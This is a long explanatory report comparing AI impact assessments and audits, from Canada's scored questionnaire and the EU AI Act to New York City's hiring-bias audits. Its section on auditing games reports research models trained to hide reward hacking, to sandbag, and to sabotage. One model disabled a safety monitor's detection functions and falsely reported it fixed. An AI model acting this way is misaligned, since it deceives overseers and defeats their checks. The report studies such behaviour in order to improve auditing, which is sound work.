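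The instructions for unknown answers also favour a lower level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also means that an unknown risk gets the lowest available score. If the loan scorer's team could not answer questions worth 14 of its 98 points, the raw score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would land in Level II without any mitigation.

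Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. The questions about data carry slightly more points than the questions about impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no points anywhere else, would score 60 out of 169 (36%), which is Level II.

The score is therefore better understood as a rule for assigning safeguards than as a measure of harm. The assessment still has an advantage over forms that organisations design for themselves, because every department answers the same questions and outsiders can check the published results, as several researchers have done.

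### What Canada's four levels require

The levels matter because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to them. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft for that round of changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed these main requirements:

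- **Level I:** The department tells clients that it uses the system and publishes a general explanation of how it works. The system can decide without a person, but staff check its quality and can override it. An assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, approves its use.
- **Level II:** The department must also have at least one qualified expert review the system, publish the review or a summary, and analyse the effects on different groups of people. Anyone whom it refuses a benefit or service receives the reasons. The system can still decide without a person.
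- **Level III:** A person must make the final decision and check the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The deputy head, who runs the department, approves the system's use.
- **Level IV:** A person must make the final decision here too. At least two experts review the system, and approval comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Under the 2023 version of the directive, a person already had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but Levels I and II required no special approval. The draft also extended the expert review to the impact assessment, so that someone outside the project would check the answers behind the score. The department still selects the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

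The human decision rule would not affect the loan scorer at first, because a loan officer already decides every application. It would matter if the department later wanted the software to refuse applicants with very low scores automatically, which the directive would forbid at Level III but not at Level II. The single mitigation point in the worked example could therefore determine whether a person has to look at each refusal.

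The 2024 draft would also have departments keep a record of complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, which an auditor could examine. If loan officers overrode the scorer twice in 10,000 applications, the scorer might be very accurate, or the officers might not be reading the applications. The auditor could find out which by giving the officers a few applications with deliberately wrong scores.

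No score prohibits a project. A system that scored 100% could still go into use if the Treasury Board approved it.

### Microsoft's template

Microsoft wrote the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) for its product teams and then published the blank form. The company's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, require teams to complete the form early in development and review it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

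The form has many of the same headings as ISO/IEC 42005, including intended uses, stakeholders, benefits, harms, failure, misuse and data, but it is organised more around individual uses. For each intended use, the team explains whether the system is fit for the purpose, who could benefit or be harmed, what role people have in operating it, and how complex the task and setting are. This is helpful when a company uses one model for several purposes. If the bank used its scorer both to judge loan applications and to choose who receives advertisements, a wrong score could mean a refused loan in the first case but only a missed leaflet in the second, and a single description of the scorer's errors would hide that difference.

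Microsoft uses triggers instead of adding up points. The team considers whether the system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. If any of these applies, the team reports the system to the company's Office of Responsible AI for further review. The loan scorer would qualify under the first trigger alone, since access to credit affects people's life opportunities. Harmless answers elsewhere on the form could not offset this, although they can in Canada's total. But triggers don't rank the systems that set them off, so the reviewers have to work out which ones deserve the most attention.

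Researchers have begun to study whether forms like these help people notice more harms, by testing three of them in a classroom. Even with better questions, Microsoft's form would be limited because the company often acts as a provider, and its product team may not know how a particular customer will use the system, or on whom.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk for certain kinds of insurance. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. The article appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up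 copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A bank that used the loan scorer would have to describe:

1. the processes in which it will use the scorer
2. how long and how often it intends to use it
3. the categories of people and groups whom the scorer is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
5. how it will put human oversight into practice
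6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints

This list is much shorter than the contents of ISO/IEC 42005. It has no separate entries for benefits, misuse or the design of the model, partly because the Act gives providers their own duties to document the system. The sixth item covers what the bank will do once harm occurs, so a bank could complete it with a good complaints procedure and no promise to look for unfair refusals before anyone complains. People with short credit histories may not know that the scorer treated them unfairly, so few would use the procedure.

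The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for enforcing the Act, and submits a completed questionnaire based on a template that the EU's AI Office has to produce. Article 27 does not require the bank to wait for a reply. In similar cases, the bank can also rely on earlier assessments, including one by the provider. This saves work, but the provider may know little about the bank's applicants, which is the problem Article 27 was meant to solve.

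*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. The report also criticises the duty's limited scope. A private company that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system under the Act, but Article 27 normally does not apply to it because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. Article 27 does not cover the invoice agent either, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

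The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scorers, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the 2027 date covers systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

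The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Late standards are a better reason to postpone providers' duties than to postpone Article 27, because a bank can describe whom its loan scorer might harm without a technical standard, although it does need an authority to notify.

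### The overlap with data protection

Data protection law already requires European banks to assess many of the same systems, so they cannot wait until December 2027. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The law gives the example of systematic, extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and automated credit scoring is an obvious case.

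The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. The description and the risk assessment closely match what Article 27 requires. A bank that has already explained how it processes loan applications, and what could go wrong for the applicants, has done much of the work for its fundamental rights assessment.

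Under the amended Article 27, the bank can therefore refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into the new one. It would still have to add anything missing, such as how often it will use the scorer or how loan officers will oversee it. According to CMS, an annex to ISO/IEC 42005 similarly helps organisations map a new impact assessment onto those they already do for privacy, security, human rights and the environment.

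Copying works better for descriptions of fact than for judgements about harm. The bank's data protection assessment could correctly conclude that its records of applicants' debts are accurate, secure and necessary, even if the scorer gives unfairly low scores to people with short credit histories. The GDPR's reference to "rights and freedoms" is wide enough to include discrimination, so a thorough data protection assessment would cover this problem. A narrow one might concentrate on security and consent, and if the bank copied from it, the fundamental rights assessment would have the same gap.

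For the data protection assessment, the bank must also ask whether it needs to process the data at all, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Article 27 doesn't require the bank to ask either question. Under that article, the bank describes the consequences of using the system, on the assumption that it will go ahead.

### Who can question the answers

An assessment's effectiveness depends on more than the quality of its questions. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), written by Moss, Watkins and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields such as environmental protection, human rights and privacy. It identifies ten components that any system of assessment has to specify, including what triggers an assessment, who carries it out and how, whether the public can read and comment on it, and what redress people get if they are harmed.

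In their account, accountability depends on a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain what it has done or plans to do, and the forum can question the explanation, pass judgement and impose consequences. If the bank completes, approves and files a form itself, it has a useful record but no outside forum.

Moss and colleagues also stress that an "impact" is a stand-in for the harm that people suffer. Assessors choose what to measure, and whatever they leave out does not count in the assessment. If the bank measures its loan scorer's impact by complaints and refusal rates, it will miss people who never applied because they had heard that the bank turns down people like them. Moss and colleagues therefore want affected communities to help decide what counts as an impact, rather than leaving the choice to the organisation and its experts.

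The table compares the five instruments on their content and on who can challenge the result:

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | Canada's tool | Microsoft's template | EU Article 27 | EU data protection assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who completes it** | Any developer, provider or user of AI | Federal departments | Microsoft's product teams | Some deployers of high-risk systems | Organisations whose use of personal data is high-risk |
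| **When** | The organisation decides | At the start of design and before use | Early in development | Before first use | Before processing starts |
| **Harms to people** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Benefits** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate item | Only through necessity and proportionality |
| **Foreseeable misuse** | Yes | In part | Yes | No separate item | No separate item |
| **Result** | Description | Score and level | Description and triggers | Description | Description and judgement of risk |
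| **Who reviews it** | Whoever the organisation chooses | Senior officials, and experts from Level II | Internal reviewers | An authority receives it but need not approve it | The data protection officer, if there is one, and sometimes the regulator |
| **Published?** | The organisation decides | Yes | Only the blank form | Not in full | Not required |
| **Can it stop a project?** | Only if the organisation allows it to | Yes, if the approver refuses | Yes, by internal decision | Not by itself | Yes, if the regulator intervenes |

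Another part of the AI Act requires public authorities, but not private banks, to enter a summary of their Article 27 findings in an EU database. Some entries, such as those on policing, are not open to the public.

Of the assessments in the table, only the data protection assessment gives an outside regulator a defined role before the system goes into use. If it shows that a high risk would remain despite the organisation's measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can give advice or prohibit the processing. But the organisation itself judges how much risk remains, so a bank that rates the remaining risk as "medium" does not have to consult the authority.

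Canada's arrangement has the opposite weakness. Anyone can read the published assessment, but a reader who finds a mistake cannot change the score. The officials who can refuse approval work for the same government as the department that wants the system, and at Levels I to III they work in that department.

None of the five guarantees the people affected by these systems a say. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their views only "where appropriate", and Canada's tool awards a few points for consultation. A department that consults nobody loses those points, but it can do without them because of how the mitigation score is calculated.

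## Experiments on whether audits and assessments find problems

A team can answer every question on an impact assessment and still overlook the most important harm. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an early experiment on whether these assessments change what people notice. Other researchers have tested audits more strictly by planting a flaw in an AI model and counting how often auditors find it.

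### Three forms in a classroom

Johnson and Heidari tested Canada's scored questionnaire, Microsoft's template and a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council, a group of federal technology officials. The participants were 38 students in a university AI ethics course. During one 80-minute online class, they worked in random teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Each team filled in one form for one of two imaginary products, both based on a lifelike video chatbot. One product interviewed job applicants, and the other let users design a conversation partner for any purpose.

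The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some also raised issues that no student had listed beforehand, such as job losses and the need for an audit trail.

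Many of the students' new concerns reflected the wording of the forms they had used. Five students listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which prompted them to consider it. Several who used the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18. This suggests that good questions can help people notice harms, but that an assessment may miss harms the form leaves out. One student complained that nothing in the Canadian form had made the team think about which groups the product could harm most.

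Several students found the Canadian score puzzling. One wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". That information could help a team improve its design, but it could equally help a department get its system under a threshold.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the forms, because no group spent the class discussing its product without one, and some people would probably change their answers the second time anyway. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive. Students also lack the experience of people who build hiring tools, and they had only a short description of the product to work from. The product didn't exist, so there was no list of real harms to check their answers against, and nobody could say whether a student who switched from "safety" to "fairness" had chosen a better priority.

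In a later study, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), eight AI practitioners from a large technology company and five compliance experts rated a completed report on an AI meeting assistant. They gave the new template average scores between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5 on four qualities, including completeness, and found it more complete and broader than a report with a typical existing structure. These ratings are opinions of the document, and a report can look complete to an expert but still omit a harm that neither the expert nor the writer has thought of.

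### Why researchers plant flaws

Suppose the bank's auditors report six problems with the loan scorer. If it has only six, they found them all, but if it has twenty, they missed 70% of them. The auditors cannot tell which is true, because the total is what they are trying to find out.

A second audit gives a rough estimate of how many problems remain unfound. If one team finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so by this estimate about four remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is about equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same kind of problem, the estimate will be too low.

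To test whether an audit finds problems, researchers can plant a flaw in a model themselves, so that they know the right answer and can count every miss. If they also include models without a planted flaw, they can count false alarms. In this kind of experiment, called an auditing game, one team prepares the models and another team investigates them without knowing what the first team did.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing auditors on a model with a deliberately planted flaw. The researchers trained a language model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and to conceal it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.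 People can therefore find a concealed flaw of this kind, but four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often they would succeed with others.

Human auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models: two that sandbagged and three harmless ones that were given odd habits that might arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

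Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so nobody should treat these figures as a general success rate. They also made the task hard on purpose. A model trained to fool auditors may be harder to catch than one that picks up a flaw by accident. Still, counting only the flaws found would have left out the three false accusations, and an audit department that raised false alarms so often would soon lose its engineers' trust.

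### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an AI auditor on the same game repeatedly, whereas a person can play only once because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI auditors. The first investigated the model from the game by Marks and colleagues and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to keep pursuing its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agent depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data, which an auditor at the provider is far more likely to have than an outsider.

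The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many conversations it flagged. The 42% figure may be too high, since Anthropic used the same game to develop and test that agent.

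Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of an existing language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

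| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many pieces of text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that got the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that supplied the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
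| Chat, and an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the auditor worse. Models that Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Other tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In one case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

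The right tool could also make a particular flaw much easier to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages instead, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a clue to investigate. With this tool, the auditor found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

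The 58% figure is generous in that every model had a planted flaw, so the auditor lost nothing by always suspecting one. It could also make nine wrong guesses for each right one, and an organisation would have to investigate all ten. However, the auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, so a current model might do better with the same tools.

Newer methods train a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. One of these, the introspection adapter, is a small add-on that makes a model say what its training has taught it. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), the adapters identified hidden behaviours in the 56 models better than any earlier method. But when Kutsyk and Zieliński tested them on seven other planted behaviours in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported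 wrong ones instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own version detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It needs the data used to give the model its new behaviour, so a provider's auditors could use it on the provider's own models, but a bank that bought a finished model probably could not.

### How the planting affects the result

An auditor's success rate depends on how researchers plant the flaw as well as on how good the auditor is. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it, and others through example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor's average success across all tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training. It fell to 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and had the stronger training,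 and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that acquires a flaw by accident.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied flaws closer to those that worry a lender or a hospital. They trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models three times each. It was best at identifying the racial bias, followed by gender and then age. It started with ten answers in which the bias was present, which is more help than a real auditor could expect.

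The auditor did much better on models that more often mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A loan-scoring model that returns only a number provides no written reasoning to examine, so the auditor's success with these medical models may not carry over to it.

Wang and colleagues also found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of a model. In one pair of published test models with equally strong planted behaviours, one held a normal conversation and the other kept repeating itself, so an organisation would be unlikely to release it. Among their own models, the effect of such damage on the auditor depended on the bias. Models that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about a racial bias, but models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about a gender bias. An auditor's success rate on damaged models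 could therefore be higher or lower than on a working product.

### People and AI auditors together

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a procedure that a company actually uses on itself. It tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur switched off the functions that detect misbehaviour and reported that it had fixed the problem.

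An AI auditor first held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge five models, without knowing that three were saboteurs or which ones they were, and classified all five correctly. The AI auditor's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three. It had observed the other two committing sabotage, but lost that evidence when it combined the results. Ten conversations with blatant sabotage among 2,100 can raise an average score on a scale of 1 to 10 by only about 0.04 points. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

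This is good evidence for having a person read the raw material, though it comes from one researcher and five models. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that made only small, plausible mistakes to be much harder to catch, and a model that recognised the audit might behave well until it was over.

AI help can also make people less careful. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested messages that might make the chatbot fail, such as a request for supplements to replace a relative's medication. Another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted the audit report.

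With help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% of attempts to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing with or without help. Students also tried more strategies, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, because even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often when the helpers were available (12.9% against 4.4%). A few said that they had started to imitate the suggestions, and that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking.

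The students were much less active in judging and reporting. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. When the AI flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the AI 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. The AI flagged 275 of 310 messages, but the students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they didn't accept all of its judgments. Still, they rated 43% of messages as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14% without it.

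The students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, so the rise to 14.2% could mean that they found more failures or that the AI made them more willing to call something a failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Planting a few flaws in the chatbot would also have shown how many each student missed.

In a second study, Park and colleagues showed the students' results to four professionals who evaluate AI for online retail. The professionals wanted to know what the students had not tested, and to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. They also wanted checks on the AI helpers, partly because an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the model it examines. One described the new role as "to manage the red teaming agents", the AI systems that carry out the attacks.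 Four people in one industry can't represent the whole profession, but the unedited reports give some support to their concern. Staff at an organisation that lets AI draft its impact assessments could similarly approve a list of harms that they haven't thought about.

### From finding flaws to preventing harm

Organisations carry out assessments and audits to prevent harm, but the researchers who ran these experiments did not follow any product into use to see whether a completed assessment led to a better design, or whether the product then harmed fewer people. Johnson and Heidari collected opinions at the end of a class, and an auditing game ends once the auditor has named the flaw or classified the model.

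To test whether assessments prevent serious incidents, an organisation could randomly choose which projects complete an assessment and compare the number of incidents later. If assessments halved the share of systems with a serious incident from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations have that many systems, and a ministry or bank might reasonably refuse to leave half of its systems unassessed.

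Researchers could run a smaller trial by planting ten problems in a project description and giving it to experienced product teams. They would count how many problems each team finds with a form, with a different form, or with an hour of ordinary discussion. This would show whether a form helps people find real problems, which the classroom study could not, but it would not measure later harm.

The auditing games also concentrate on the model, so none of these auditors had to find a missing approval, an altered record or a supplier who split one bill into two. An internal audit team could test itself on such failures with little effort. With the board's agreement, someone outside the team could add 20 improper payments to a copy of the invoice agent's records before the yearly audit. If the auditors found five, they would know that they had missed 75% of the planted errors and could change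 their methods.

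## Completed assessments and mandated audits, checked afterwards

Completed assessments and audits show what organisations write down in practice. Researchers can compare these records with other evidence, such as the experiences of the people affected or a second auditor's findings from the same files, although there is no list of planted flaws to check them against. Canada and New York City are unusually good sources because both require organisations to publish some of this work.

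### Canada's register of AI systems

In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems in federal institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as a system's status and developer, and read the descriptions for what departments disclosed about data, procedures and the judgement of staff. One researcher did the first round of reading, and the team settled disagreements by discussion but did not measure how often separate readers agreed. Another team might therefore classify some descriptions differently, though the counts from the fixed fields would stay the same.

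About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, and only a small share were for the public. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Departments built 43% of the systems themselves and outside vendors built 38%. Microsoft supplied 46 systems. About 24% of the entries, or roughly 100 systems, did not specify what data the system used.

Das and colleagues found that departments described what their systems could do and how much time they would save, but rarely how they trained staff to interpret the outputs or recognise failures. Some departments called a system a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may make mistakes. Others stressed accuracy and reliability, and many mentioned no risks or limits, even for systems that classify or summarise documents and will certainly make some mistakes.

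A border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 of the government's banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. It does not specify whether a flag obliges an officer to search someone or is only advice, although this determines how much harm a false match could do.

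The register also contained few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, the scored questionnaires that Canada's directive requires. Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had a published assessment. This figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure non-compliance, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. A department doesn't need an assessment for a tool that translates its internal memos, for example. The 86% figure doesn't separate tools that need an assessment from those that don't, because a tool that border officers use to flag travellers also counts as internal, since the officers are employees. Outsiders could calculate a compliance rate if each entry stated whether the directive required an assessment and linked to the result.

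### A visa assessment and the applicants' side

Canada's immigration department has published an assessment of the software that sorts temporary visa applications from abroad. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared this assessment and an expert review of the system with what applicants wrote online.

The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each of these applicants is admissible to Canada, and only officers can refuse an application. The department does not show officers the sorting rules or the software's analysis, so that neither can influence their decisions.

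The assessment rated the system Level II, or moderate impact. The department answered that the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, because the software only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows immigration law. Only 9 of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions call for a long answer, which leaves little room to explain such a judgement. The department also reported that it had documented its bias tests, its audit trail and the cases in which officers overrode the system, but many of these documents are not public. Readers can learn that the department has a process for testing bias, but not what the tests found. The assessment mentions bias testing for gender but includes little about nationality or wealth, which applicants asked about most.

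The National Research Council, a government research agency, carried out the expert review. Its reviewers examined the model, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. They called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and suggested also trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This was a real check on the modelling, but the reviewers paid much less attention to how officers decide cases, and the department's claim that the system does little harm depends heavily on those officers.

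To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers read those in the three topics specifically about temporary visas, roughly 5% of the total. Applicants compared bank balances and waiting times to work out what the department wanted. One said an officer had refused a friend for insufficient funds after the friend declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover. Another, whose baby was due in November, wanted her parents there for support but feared that a second refusal would harm their later chances. A third reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

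Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment fails to treat waiting as a harm. The department regards a refusal as reversible, and a person can indeed apply again, but a visa that arrives after the birth is of little use to the mother.

The posts are much weaker evidence about the software itself. People who got a visa quickly have less reason to post, and an applicant cannot tell whether a delay came from the sorting, a shortage of officers or a missing document. Officers make all the refusals, so a complaint about one may have nothing to do with the software. The study identifies a kind of harm that the assessment left out, but doesn't establish how much of it the system causes.

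The department could find out from its own files. Suppose the software fast-tracks 60% of applicants from one country and 20% from another, and that a fast-tracked application takes 30 days and any other takes 200. The average wait would be 98 days for the first country (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 200) and 166 days for the second. The software would have refused nobody, but people from the second country would wait 68 days longer on average. Some of that gap might be justified if their applications were more complex, which an auditor with access to the files could check.

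### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have outcomes of this kind measured for hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or judge employees for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The employer must also publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary of the law and its enforcement by the law firm DLA Piper.

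The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women:

- The selection rate for men is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40.
- The selection rate for women is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30.
- The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

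If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.30 can comply by having the audit done, publishing the result and giving the notices. That employer could still lose a case under ordinary discrimination law. Local Law 144 therefore relies on applicants, journalists, lawyers and others to read the figures and respond.

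To interpret the ratio, they would also need to know how many people applied. If the tool in the example treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants (12 of 30 men and 6 of 20 women), the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap this large would occur by chance about half the time.

A single ratio can also hide what happens in particular jobs. Here are the same 500 applicants, divided between two invented jobs:

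| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 30 of 100 (0.30) | 0.60, for women |
| Clerks | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 30 of 100 (0.30) | 0.67, for men |
| **Both jobs** | **120 of 300 (0.40)** | **60 of 200 (0.30)** | **0.75, for women** |

The overall figure shows a smaller disparity than the figure for either job, and it doesn't show that the tool favours women for one of them. An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants could have done the work. An employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by selecting four more women at random.

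The law's definition of a covered tool leaves a larger gap. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. If a recruiter gives a software score the same weight as an interview, the employer needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives its score.

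### Who published, and who checked

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the first large count, made soon after enforcement began. For the study, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and candidate notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could be either a violation or a sign that the law does not apply. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.80. That might mean that most hiring tools are fairly even-handed, but employers with poor results also had a good reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The count is now old and covers only the law's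 first months.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

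Few real cases resemble the experiments with planted flaws as closely as this one, in which two teams examined the same material and one found far more than the other. The comparison doesn't give a precise error rate, because the 17 are potential problems that nobody has proved to be violations, and several could belong to one company. If all 17 were real and included the city's single finding, the department would have caught one of them, or about 6%.

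The Comptroller's audit also found that the department did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office. This suggests that the reviewers missed problems partly because they skipped the procedure, rather than because the problems were hard to see.

The department learned about violations mainly through complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Many applicants may also not have complained because, without a notice, they did not know that software had screened their applications.

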